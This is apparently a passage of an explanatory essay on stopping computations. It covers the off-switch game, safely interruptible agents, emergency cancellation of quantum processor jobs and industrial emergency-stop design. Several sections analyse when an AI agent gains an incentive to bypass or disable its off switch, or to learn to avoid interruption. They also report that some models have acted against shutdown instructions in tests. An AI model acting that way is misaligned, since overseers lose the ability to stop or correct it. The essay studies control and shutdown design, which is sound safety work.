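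Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that approximate methods could reduce the error rate to any level above zero, and that engineers already prove restricted programs correct, for example in train scheduling. They argue, but do not prove, that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. They do not establish how much usefulness a given restriction would sacrifice.

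### Stopping a program without predicting it

If an operator runs HaltHarm with a timer that cuts the power after a million steps, the harmful action can begin only if *T* finishes within that limit. The operator can check this by running only *T*, in isolation, for a million steps. The timer thus makes an undecidable question decidable, though the check may take as long as the run itself. Even without this check, the operator knows the program will stop by step one million.

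The timer does not prevent harm that occurs before that step. An operator who doesn't know what a program will do has to set the limit shorter than the process safety time, and for some harms that limit may be too short for the program to do useful work. The rehearsal also requires a copy of the input, which is hard to obtain when the input is the state of the world.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building a time limit into the AI's design so that it always reaches a final state after a finite number of steps. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this helps only with one fixed system at a time. Checking even a fixed, finite system can take impractically long, and no procedure can check all possible finite systems. If an AI rewrites its own program, a certificate for the old version does not cover the new one. He proves that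 no general procedure can determine in advance whether a safety property will still hold after the next change.

His broader conclusion, that only "narrow" systems can have lasting certificates, depends heavily on his definitions. He treats open-ended self-modification as part of what makes an AI general, so an AI that may change itself only after passing a new check would not count as general. His objection also concerns certification, whereas an external timer works equally well before and after a program modifies itself, as long as neither version can alter the timer.

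In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He agrees that engineers can verify a simple noughts-and-crosses program, but concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He regards shut-off mechanisms and restricted environments as temporary measures at best, and holds that partial safety counts as no safety when human extinction is possible. He also notes that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. But the lack of a proof is not evidence that it is unsolvable, and an emergency stop is useful even if it only gives people more time to respond.

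### The off-switch game

A stop mechanism is less reliable if the program it controls can interfere with it. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation would be a useful subgoal for almost any objective, even in a machine with no survival instinct, because a machine that is off cannot complete its task. Nate Soares and colleagues tried in 2015 to remove the incentive by adjusting an agent's goals so that being switched off made no difference to its score. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues report that this approach at best makes the agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

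Their alternative is an agent that is uncertain about its objective. In the game, a robot considers an action whose value to a human is *U*. The robot aims to maximize that value but has only probabilities for *U*. It can bypass the human and act, which yields *U*; switch itself off, which yields 0; or *defer*, which means announcing the action and waiting for the human to either permit it or switch the robot off.

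A human who knows *U* and chooses correctly permits the action when *U* is positive and otherwise switches the robot off. Deferring then yields whichever is larger, *U* or 0, written max(*U*, 0). Whatever *U* turns out to be, this is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages, so

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the average over the robot's probabilities. The left side is the expected value of deferring, and the right side is the expected value of the better of the other two options. If *U* could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better. The human's decision gives the robot information about *U*, and free information never makes a good decision-maker worse off on average.

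For example, suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human prevents the bad outcome.

However, if the human makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, the robot completes a good action with probability 0.6 × 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.2. Deferring is then worth 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2, which is still the best option. If the robot is more confident, with probabilities of 0.95 for +10 and 0.05 for −20, acting is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 and deferring to the same human is worth 7.6 − 0.2 = 7.4, so the robot does better by bypassing the switch.

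| Robot's belief about *U* | Act | Switch off | Defer, human never errs | Defer, human errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (60%) or −20 (40%) | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| +10 (95%) or −20 (5%) | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

In the first case, deferring remains the best option until the human errs about 43% of the time. In the second, acting becomes better at an error rate of about 9.5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor, so giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

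They also work out the case in which the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here π′ measures how quickly the human becomes more likely to permit an action as its value rises, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's default choice. The first term is the gain from the human's tendency to overrule the robot for good reasons, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose on average if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the bell curve and the original model of human error typically unrealistic. It generalises the result to any belief and any pattern of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

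Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that exaggerated uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to defer but makes it less useful, because it becomes worse at choosing which action to propose. This loss of usefulness grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Objections to the off-switch game

An agent's uncertainty tends to shrink as it learns, and so does its incentive to defer. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. One reply, that an agent that really knows what people want needs less correction, assumes the agent's confidence is justified. Suppose the robot believes the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05 when they are really 0.6 and 0.4. It bypasses the human because it expects a value of 8.5. The true expected value is −2, compared with 3.2 for deferring. An off switch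 matters most when the agent is confidently wrong, but in this model such an agent has no incentive to leave the switch alone.

The human in the game is also the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch and investigate for itself before deciding whether to act. They study a single decision and leave repeated ones to later work.

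The basic game also does not allow for a robot that knows more than the human. If the robot in the first example has learned that *U* is +10 but cannot tell the human, a perfectly rational human who knows only the original probabilities will calculate an average of −2 and press the switch. Deferring yields 0 and acting yields 10, so the robot has an incentive to bypass even a human who makes no reasoning errors. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the players cannot observe everything. Better communication would remove the incentive in this example if the human had good reason to believe the robot's reports.

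The game also assumes that somebody can build an agent that aims to maximize a human's utility and holds accurate probabilities about that utility. Developers do not specify the goals of current AI models in this way, so the theorem is an argument for a kind of design and does not predict how existing systems behave. In tests, some current models have acted against a shutdown instruction.

### How interruptions can distort learning

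An agent that never reasons about its off switch could still learn to avoid it. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that its designers assign to outcomes. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. If both jobs take equally long, outdoor work brings an average of 0.5, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

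Orseau and Armstrong assume that operators already have a button to interrupt an agent and ask how to keep the agent from learning to avoid or seek it, although the World Economic Forum's website reported their research as a plan for a "kill switch". They define an agent as *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

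"Safely Interruptible Agents" first redefines interruption. In its warehouse example, the shutdown looks to the robot like a result of going outside. The paper instead has the interruption temporarily replace the robot's choice of action, so the record reads as though the robot had decided to stop. Whether the robot then learns the wrong lesson depends on how its algorithm uses the record.

*Q-learning* and *Sarsa* are two standard algorithms. Both keep an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action they move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

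- Q-learning: *r* + γ × the highest Q available in the next situation
- Sarsa: *r* + γ × the Q of the action the agent actually takes next

Here *r* is the immediate reward, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning assumes the best possible next action, even if an operator has just forced a different one. Sarsa uses the forced action, so interruptions lower its estimates.

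Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference using an example with two situations, pictured here as a depot and a workshop. A robot at the depot can do a routine job there for a reward of 0.9, or go to the workshop for a reward of 1 and keep earning 1 per step there. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, always choosing the workshop is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always choosing the routine job is worth 1.8.

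Suppose an operator interrupts half of the steps in the workshop and forces an action that earns nothing. That action is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, counting the rewards that follow it. Q-learning's target for going to the workshop remains 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Sarsa's target is 2 when nobody interrupts the next step and 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 when somebody does. The average is 1.75, which is below 1.8, and it falls further as the lower estimates feed into later ones. An agent trained with Sarsa therefore ends up choosing the routine job, where nobody interrupts it. A small change to Sarsa fixes this. When an operator forces an action, the update instead uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy.

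The guarantee requires some interruptions to fail while the agent is learning. Otherwise the agent might never try certain actions in situations where people always stop it, and could not learn their value. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is sufficient for the button to work with probability 1 − *c*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the agent has been in that situation and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1, the button still fails one time in ten after 100 visits. A smaller constant makes failures rarer but slows exploration. In an emergency, an operator would reasonably prefer a button that always works, even if the agent learned less well as a result.

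The results for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa also assume a finite environment in which the agent can reach any situation from any other. This excludes irreversible accidents, which are a main reason for having an emergency stop. The guarantee concerns only what the agent eventually learns from unlimited experience, so it doesn't cover how the agent behaves while it is still learning.

Orseau and Armstrong partly answer the complaint that their environments are too simple. They prove a weaker version of the guarantee for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They present this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. It does refute that claim, but nobody could build the agent because its calculations are uncomputable.

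"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether its approach extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models, so the results for Q-learning do not automatically apply to those models. Groups of agents pose another difficulty, because interrupting one agent changes the experience the others learn from.

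*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) treats the problem as part of *corrigibility*, the broader aim of building an agent that lets its makers correct their mistakes. The makers do not always want the agent to learn to ignore interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that someone switches off every night at 2 a.m. It should accept the interruption but also plan for it, so that it does not leave a task in a bad state. They think this may require a completely different solution.

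## Stopping a working quantum processor from outside

The theorems about the halt qubit do not prevent an operator from stopping a quantum program. Some writers on technology policy nevertheless expect quantum machines to be unusually hard to control. *Quantum Event Horizon*, an essay by the legal scholar Mauritz Kop on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, predicts that AI agents will gain quantum capabilities within three to five years. Kop argues that entanglement, the randomness of quantum measurement and the disturbance caused by observation make direct monitoring and control "significantly harder than for classical AI". Such an agent could develop internal states that auditors cannot read with conventional methods and perform trillions of operations per second, too many for a person to oversee.

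One of Kop's more speculative remedies is "control via decoherence", a kill switch that would force a rogue agent's quantum processor to collapse into a simpler, classical state. If this would work, the fragility of quantum states makes a processor easier to halt. Kop is right that this fragility also makes a processor harder to inspect. The evidence on halting comes from machines already in operation.

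### What happens when the controls stop

On a superconducting processor, the program makes no progress once the electronics stop sending microwave pulses. The quantum state then decays by itself. Physicists describe this decay with two numbers: the coherence time, written *T*₂, and the *lifetime*, *T*₁, which is the typical time before a qubit in |1⟩ loses its energy and drops to |0⟩. If the decay is exponential, the fraction of coherence left after a time *t* is

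e^(−*t*/*T*₂).

*2D transmons with lifetimes and coherence times exceeding 1 millisecond* (Bland, Bahrami and colleagues, 2025) describes superconducting qubits with unusually long lifetimes. The best qubit had a lifetime of up to 1.68 milliseconds and averaged 1 millisecond over 88 hours, while the average across 45 qubits was 0.45 milliseconds. One qubit studied in detail had a coherence time of about 0.2 milliseconds. One millisecond after its pulses stopped, about 0.7% (e⁻⁵) of its coherence would remain. A qubit with a coherence time of 1 millisecond would reach that level after 5 milliseconds, before anyone could read an alarm.

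Large entangled states decay even sooner. If 100 such qubits are in an equal superposition of all zeros and all ones, and each loses coherence independently, their decay factors multiply. The coherence of the whole state is then e^(−100*t*/*T*₂), which falls to 0.7% after 10 microseconds.

Published coherence times can also overstate how long a state survives after a stop. Experimenters often measure these times with an *echo*, an extra control pulse partway through the wait that cancels the effect of slow noise. An operator who stops all the pulses removes this protection.

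Trapped ions hold their state much longer. In 2017 a group at Tsinghua University reported a coherence time of more than ten minutes for a single ion, using a long series of control pulses. *Helios* (Ransford, Allman and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial processor made by Quantinuum, in which electric fields hold 98 barium ions above a chip. Lasers cool the ions, carry out the gates and read the results. The machine moves ions into the laser beams in batches, so one layer of gates across all 98 qubits takes about 55 milliseconds.

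Ransford and colleagues also measured how much error the qubits accumulate while they wait. They moved and cooled the ions as they would when running a program, but left out the two-qubit gates. Their fitted formula for the average error per qubit after *l* rounds is roughly 0.0005*l* + 0.00007*l*². After eight rounds, or 0.44 seconds, the average error is about 0.85%. For a superconducting qubit like the one in the decay example, 0.44 seconds is more than 2,000 coherence times. The errors add up across the 98 qubits, so a state that involves the whole register degrades faster than the state of any single ion.

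An operator who only stops sending gates to an ion processor may therefore leave much of the quantum state intact for a while. Erasing it requires measuring or resetting the ions. In a measurement on Helios, one laser moves ions in |0⟩ to a different energy level, and others then make the ions in |1⟩ glow. A reset uses lasers to drive each ion into a known starting state. Helios can measure or reset ions only in its eight operation zones, which hold 16 qubits at a time, so it would need seven batches to process all 98 ions. A layer that includes cooling and gates also takes seven batches and lasts 55 milliseconds, which suggests that a full reset would take about that long or less. Cutting the voltages that confine the ions would also end the computation, but the ions would escape and the operators would have to load new ones.

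Neutral-atom processors hold uncharged atoms in tightly focused laser beams. *Fast, continuous and coherent atom replacement in a neutral atom qubit array* (2025) reports a coherence time of 0.69 seconds, limited by slow changes in the magnetic field, and 7 seconds with a single echo. The atoms stay in place much longer than their quantum states last, with a typical trap lifetime of two hours in *A cryogenic neutral-atom platform with full optical access and 2-hour trap lifetime* (2026). Switching off the trapping lasers releases the atoms and ends the computation. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) warns that stray light from beams meant only for loading new atoms can also spoil a computation by decohering the qubits in use.

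| Qubit | Coherence time | Time until about 0.7% remains |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting, from the decay example | 0.2 ms | 1 ms |
| Neutral atom, no echo | 0.69 s | 3.5 s |
| Neutral atom, one echo | 7 s | 35 s |
| Single ion with a long series of control pulses | more than 10 min | more than 50 min |

The last column assumes exponential decay throughout, which is only a rough guide when slow noise dominates.

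The gradual loss of atoms used to limit how long a neutral-atom machine could run. *Continuous operation of a coherent 3,000-qubit system* (2025) demonstrates a machine that can load up to 30,000 new qubits per second while the stored ones keep their coherence. According to the *Strategic Plan*, everything needed to run processors with more than 10,000 physical qubits continuously now exists. Operators can't count on such machines stopping because they run out of atoms. But continuous operation needs a steady supply of laser light and control pulses, and operators can switch off both.

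D-Wave's quantum annealers also use superconducting chips but work differently. The user supplies a number for each qubit and each connected pair of qubits, and together these numbers define an energy for every string of 0s and 1s. The machine gradually changes its controls so that the qubits tend to settle into a string with low energy, which represents a good solution. One pass typically takes microseconds and leaves every qubit with a definite value. To stop an annealer, the operator only has to prevent the next pass from starting.

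### Forced decoherence as a kill switch

Kop's kill switch would not require new physics, since engineers already have to work hard to prevent decoherence. In the qubit that Bland and colleagues studied in detail, stray microwave photons in the readout circuit were a significant source of noise, even though the circuit held an average of only 0.005 of them. An ordinary readout pulse delivers far more energy, so the electronics could erase the whole quantum state by reading every qubit at once.

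Error correction would not protect a processor against its own operators, because they control the electronics that run the correction. An operator could ruin a long calculation just by making the qubits noisier, since error correction is very sensitive to small disturbances. Bland and colleagues note that halving the physical error rate would make one large error-correcting code perform about 10,000 times better. By the same formula, doubling the rate would make the code perform about 10,000 times worse.

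After decoherence ruins a calculation, the control electronics can still send the remaining pulses, read the qubits and deliver random strings as if they were an answer. If another system acts on the output automatically, a wrong answer could do more harm than no answer. An emergency stop should therefore end the job and block its output, as well as destroy the quantum state.

The larger weakness is that the agent Kop imagines also has conventional parts. Its weights, stored files and access to tools would remain on ordinary servers after its qubits collapsed. Cruise and Oates point out that anyone who trained an AI on a quantum computer would have to reload the data for every iteration, so even a quantum learning system would depend heavily on conventional machines. They also estimate that trapped-ion processors are about 1,000 times slower than a modern graphics chip, the kind that runs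 most AI models. Kop's concern about operations too fast for human oversight therefore applies mainly to the conventional parts, which collapsing the qubits would not stop.

### Cancelling a job over the internet

Most users reach quantum processors through cloud services and stop a job with a cancel command. According to IBM's *Monitor or cancel a job*, users can cancel a queued or running job but cannot resume it afterwards. IonQ, which operates trapped-ion processors, also lets users cancel queued and running jobs, but may still bill them for any part that has already run, according to its *Cancel a job*.

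D-Wave makes a weaker commitment. Its page on customer software, *dwave.cloud.computation.Future.cancel*, describes cancelling as a "best-effort attempt to prevent execution". D-Wave's *SAPI REST Interface* explains that the service cancels a running problem if the request arrives in time, and otherwise the problem runs to completion. It includes an example of each outcome.

Pasqal, which makes neutral-atom machines, warns in *Cancel Job* that cancelling a job already running on hardware "may not take effect immediately". Microsoft's Azure Quantum service passes customers' jobs to several hardware companies. All of them can cancel waiting jobs, but some cannot cancel a job that is already running.

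Amazon Braket, a similar service, responds to a successful request with the status CANCELLING or CANCELLED, according to AWS's *CancelQuantumTask*. CANCELLING means only that cancellation has begun. A request can fail if the caller lacks permission or if the service has received too many requests in a short time. An emergency script that cancels hundreds of tasks one by one might exceed the request limit. IonQ and D-Wave let customers cancel a list of jobs with a single request.

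Status messages don't always show what the processor is doing. IBM marks a job as "In progress" when conventional computers start preparing it, and the job may then wait for its turn on the processor, which runs one job at a time. A user who cancels at this stage can't tell from the status whether the quantum part had begun. MathWorks' *cancel* describes a MATLAB command for cancelling tasks on the Amazon and IBM services. A successful request changes the task's status to "finished", so an investigator can't tell from the status alone whether the task ended early.

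None of these companies states a maximum time between a cancel request and the actual stop, or describes a way for customers to confirm that the hardware has stopped, apart from checking the status. An emergency plan needs both. Without a maximum time, planners cannot tell whether the processor would stop within the process safety time. However, the documentation covers only what customers can do. Staff at the company that runs a processor can stop its control electronics directly, and may be able to do so quickly even though no limit is published.

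Pasqal's command works only for the owner of the job. A safety officer who wanted to stop a colleague's job would have to find that colleague or persuade Pasqal to intervene, and either could take much longer than the command itself.

### When a cancel command is fast enough

A short job may finish before even a quick command can stop it. D-Wave's documentation records four problems that ran on a quantum processor, each taking about 0.2 seconds from submission to solution. Nobody could have noticed something wrong and reacted in that time. In two examples of successful cancellation, both on a slower service that combines quantum and conventional computing, about 1.1 seconds passed between submission and cancellation. These are illustrations in a manual, so they do not establish how long cancelling usually takes.

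A superconducting processor can finish almost as quickly. If it completes one shot every 250 microseconds, a job of 4,000 shots takes one second, so a cancel command that takes two seconds to work would take effect only after every shot had been measured. Helios is much slower. At 55 milliseconds per layer, a ten-layer program takes at least 0.55 seconds per shot, and 1,000 shots take more than nine minutes. During the same two-second delay, Helios would run about four extra shots.

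If a job finishes before anyone can react, staff can still hold the results on the company's servers until somebody has reviewed the job.

### Lost results and lost evidence

An operator who waits for the current shot to end loses no quantum work, and on most superconducting machines the wait is less than a millisecond. Whether the customer receives the results of earlier shots depends on the service.

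The lost quantum state would have been poor evidence anyway, and an investigator would learn more from the conventional records. IBM lets users retrieve past jobs, including the processor's error rates and calibration data at the time. D-Wave's records can include the submitted problem, its settings, the time, the submitter's access token, and the answer. If a program measured some qubits partway through, the results may show which path it took.

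These records remain after a power cut to the processor, but a careless clean-up could delete them. An emergency procedure should therefore require staff to copy the program and its logs before anyone deletes the job or closes the account. Copying them does not have to delay the shutdown, because they are stored on separate machines.

### Long error-corrected runs

The longer a run has lasted, the more work is lost by aborting it. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that a quantum computer with fewer than a million noisy qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number in less than a week. Numbers of this size protect much of today's encrypted communication. Gidney assumed that the machine would complete one round of error correction every microsecond, or about 600 billion rounds in a week.

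No existing processor is close to the size of Gidney's machine. *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (2026) reports calculations with error-corrected qubits on Helios, which has 98 physical qubits. "Break-even" is the point at which encoded qubits start to outperform the physical qubits they are made of. Passing it is an important step, but Gidney's machine would need thousands of times as many physical qubits as Helios has.

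Halting the larger machine would be no harder than halting a small one. If the electronics stopped for one millisecond, the machine would miss 1,000 rounds of correction, and physical qubits with a coherence time of 200 microseconds would have about 0.7% of their coherence left. Operators would have to stop the electronics, however, because they could not end an error-corrected computation just by waiting.

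A false alarm would also waste more work. Programmers may be able to divide the factoring calculation into several shots, but a single shot could still last for hours, and an abort would lose everything computed since that shot began. Staff who know this might hesitate to press the button, and slow decisions are already a weakness of emergency stops.

The operator could avoid this by pausing the program, withholding its remaining gates and leaving the error correction running while staff investigated. Errors would still accumulate slowly, and the processor could do no other work during the pause. Staff must also be able to trust the control software. If they suspect that somebody has tampered with it, they should abort and accept the loss.

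### Conventional computers that start the job again

Many quantum programs run as part of a longer conventional program. In a *hybrid* algorithm, a conventional computer chooses settings for a quantum circuit, reads the results, adjusts the settings and submits the circuit again, perhaps thousands of times. Cancelling one quantum task interrupts only that step, and the conventional program may submit the task again.

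Amazon Braket has one command that stops a single quantum task and another, described in AWS's *CancelJob*, that cancels a whole hybrid job, including the conventional program. If a customer runs the conventional program on a private computer, Amazon cannot stop it and would have to block the customer's access to prevent the program from submitting anything more.

The quantum part of a hybrid job can be small. In one example from D-Wave's documentation, a hybrid problem ran for 4.99 seconds and used the quantum processor for 0.24 seconds, or about 5% of that time. Switching off only the quantum processor would have left most of this computation untouched.

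Blocking the customer's access first prevents the conventional program from submitting another task after staff cancel the running one. Staff can then cancel the queued jobs and finally the running one. If the running task is itself dangerous, one person can block access while another cancels the task.

### Why operators should leave the refrigerator on

Superconducting processors work at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, inside a dilution refrigerator. Operators can stop the computation by turning off the control pulses, without warming the processor. The chip can then stay cold for as long as necessary.

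Cutting all the power would also halt the computation, but the refrigerator would warm over the following hours, and its liquid helium would turn to gas and take up far more space. The gas needs a route to a storage tank or out through a relief valve, because otherwise the pressure could damage the equipment or injure someone. Whether the gas is released without human help depends on the fail-safe design. Cooling the refrigerator down again usually takes days.

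Engineers then have to recalibrate the processor, because the best settings for the control pulses change over time. Even in normal operation, the lifetimes that Bland and colleagues measured for a typical qubit varied by about a third of their average. IBM runs calibration tasks on the processor itself, and customers' jobs have to wait until those tasks finish. Ion and neutral-atom machines also need calibration. Helios measures changes in its magnetic field about every five seconds and corrects for them, so even a short interruption of its control system would leave it slightly miscalibrated.

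A person who suspects a dangerous computation needs a control, separate from the main power switch, that stops the pulses and blocks the output. The main power switch is for fires, floods and electrical accidents. If the only emergency control also shuts down the refrigerator, staff will lose days of work to every false alarm, so they may wait too long before using it.

### Reading the program before it runs

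Inspection is most useful before the run. The machine's owner can read a customer's quantum program unless the customer uses blind quantum computing. Customers write programs for Quantinuum's Helios in the company's language, Guppy, or in others such as Q# and OpenQASM. A problem for D-Wave's annealers is a list of numbers, one for each qubit it uses and one for each connection between them. Staff can compare these files with known algorithms and refuse a job before it runs.

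Someone who reads a quantum program may not understand what it will do. Programs with a recognisable structure, such as a circuit for factoring large numbers, are the easiest to screen. D-Wave's lists are harder to interpret because they don't show what the variables represent, and the same kind of numbers could describe delivery routes or molecules. Cruise and Oates add that engineers know little about how to build up tests of a complex quantum program from simple test cases.

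Newer control systems make it harder to tell from a program's text whether it will stop. The software on Helios accepts loops and conditions that depend on measurements made during the run. Turing's result on the halting problem applies to such programs, so operators need a time limit. IBM's service has a maximum execution time, which counts only the time the processor is reserved for the job.

Programs on Helios can also contact outside computers. Ransford and colleagues describe one that called a conventional server mid-run and received instructions for measuring each qubit. Someone who read the program beforehand would have seen the call but not the instructions. A careful operator would have to review the server's program as well, or prohibit such calls and lose some useful applications.

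The same software lets programmers make a program end early under specified conditions, such as an unexpected measurement result. This is a modest version of another of Kop's suggestions, "self-policing" quantum circuits that cannot carry out prohibited operations. Every gate passes through conventional electronics, so engineers could add a filter there instead of building the restriction into the qubits. Deciding what to prohibit is difficult because a harmful program and a harmless one can use exactly the same gates. A filter would have to evaluate whole programs, and would then have the same limits as a human reader.

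## How industrial emergency stops are designed and tested

Engineers at refineries, factories and particle accelerators treat an emergency stop as a machine that can itself fail and needs testing. They also treat it as a last resort. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, describes it as a backup for emergencies, not the main way to reduce risk.

### Three ways to stop a machine

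IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains how they apply to a robot arm. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop uses the controls to bring the robot to rest in an orderly way, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the robot to rest but leaves the power on, and the robot keeps its place on its path.

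Category 0 suits a machine that stops safely by itself, or one whose controls can no longer be trusted. A heavy drum might coast for 40 seconds after a category 0 stop cuts its power, but stop in four if its own motor brakes it. Category 1 is better for that drum, provided the controls work for those four seconds. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, a trade article, treats category 1 as the normal emergency stop. The sensor manufacturer wenglor's *Stop Category* page allows category 0 or 1 in case of danger and restricts category 2 to changes of operating mode. Category 2 leaves the power on, so a fault in the controls could set the machine moving again.

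Unplugging a server is a category 0 stop, saving a checkpoint before unplugging it is a category 1 stop, and pausing the computation resembles a category 2 stop.

### Fail-safe design and separate controls

*Fail-safe* design means that a loss of power or signal puts the machine in its safe state. On a fuel line, for example, an electric current can hold a valve open against a spring. If a wire breaks, the current stops and the spring closes the valve. Engineers call this "de-energise to trip", where a trip is an automatic shutdown. The safe state depends on the hazard, so a valve on a cooling-water line would usually spring open instead.

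A pump that has to start in an emergency cannot work this way, because it needs power to act. In such "energise to trip" systems, a broken wire disables the stop without anyone noticing. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008), which reproduces international guidance from 2003 that has since been revised, advises engineers to consider a hand-operated control beside such equipment. The cancel commands of cloud quantum services have the same weakness, since a job keeps running if the command is lost.

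The Indian edition covers *safety instrumented systems*, which shut down part of a plant automatically. Sensors measure the hazard, a logic unit determines when to act, and final elements, usually valves, carry out the stop. A typical task is to close a valve within five seconds when vessel pressure reaches 100 bar.

Engineers normally keep the emergency shutdown system separate from the control system that runs the plant, so that one fault can't both cause an emergency and disable the stop. For example, if both systems share a level sensor that sticks at a low reading, the control system opens the inlet to refill the tank, and the shutdown system, which receives the same reading, lets it overflow. A shared valve creates a similar problem. If the two systems must share one, the Bureau of Indian Standards recommends connecting the shutdown system to a switch that cuts power at the valve, which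 overrides any command from the control system.

Keeping the two systems separate also lets staff modify the everyday controls without touching the safety equipment, and fewer people need permission to reprogram that equipment. Designers may add a manual button that bypasses both systems.

### Fitting the stop into the process safety time

The process safety time starts when the fault occurs, which may be well before the alarm. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a note from an association of industrial equipment users, adds that the shutdown system should be fast enough even in the worst case. *Revamps 2025 Issue*, from the refining magazine PTQ, divides the process safety time into the time before the measurement reaches the trip point and the time left after that.

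For example, a vessel might normally run at 80 bar and be able to withstand 110. If a fault raises the pressure by 1 bar every three seconds, the process safety time is 90 seconds. The pressure reaches a trip point of 100 bar after 60 seconds, which leaves 30 seconds for the shutdown. A sensor that takes two seconds, a logic unit that takes one and a valve that takes ten would finish in 13 seconds, with the pressure just above 104 bar.

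*Interlock System Response Time*, a forum post on Instrumentation Tools, gives a rule of thumb that the stop should finish within half the available time, which is 15 seconds in this example. The margin allows for ageing equipment and for uncertainty about how fast the pressure will rise. Dearden warns in *Specifying SIF Response Time* that response times can grow as equipment ages, especially for valves in fluids that leave deposits. If the valve in the example slowed from ten seconds to 28, the stop would come one second too late.

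Lowering the trip point to 90 bar would double the time available to respond, but ordinary fluctuations would then cause more false trips. An alarm at 90 bar would give an operator only 47 seconds to understand the problem and press the button, because the equipment would need 13 of the remaining 60 seconds. The Bureau of Indian Standards lets designers assume at most a tenfold reduction in risk from an alarm and a human response, unless the whole chain, including the person, meets the standard for safety systems. Even then, the operator needs written instructions, training and enough time.

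### How often an emergency stop fails

A valve that has rusted open looks like a working one until someone tries to close it. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. They call each occasion when the emergency stop is needed a *demand*, and the chance that the stop fails on such an occasion is the *probability of failure on demand*, or PFD.

If such failures occur at a constant rate λ and staff test the equipment at intervals of *T*, then approximately

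PFD ≈ λ*T*/2.

Suppose λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure every 57 years, and staff test the stop once a year (*T* = 8,760 hours). The chance of a failure during the year is λ*T*, about 1.75%. The failure is equally likely at any point in the year, so it stays hidden for six months on average. The PFD is therefore about 0.88%, which means the stop fails on roughly one demand in 114. If dangerous pressure builds up once every ten years, the stop fails to prevent an accident about once every 1,140 years.

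Engineers grade safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL). Knowt's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a set of study notes, gives the usual bands.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk divided by |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

At 0.88%, the example falls just within SIL 2, provided the rate covers the sensor, logic unit and valve together. The level applies to the whole safety function, so an excellent logic unit cannot make up for a poor valve. These bands apply when demands come no more than about once a year. For more frequent demands, engineers use a scale based on failures per hour.

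The formula also assumes that old equipment fails no more often than new equipment. Control Global notes that this assumption suits electronics better than mechanical parts, particularly when tests are far apart.

### Why a second channel helps less than expected

Designers can make the stop more reliable by adding a second sensor, logic unit and valve, so that either set, or *channel*, can stop the process alone. If the two channels failed independently, the PFD would be (λT)²/3, or about 0.01%, and the stop would fail on about one demand in 9,800.

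In practice some causes disable both channels at once, such as a software error, a frozen air line or a technician who calibrates both sensors wrongly. Engineers write β for the share of failures that have a common cause. 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives a formula for this case. Leaving out repair times and the failures that the equipment detects by itself, it becomes

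PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2.

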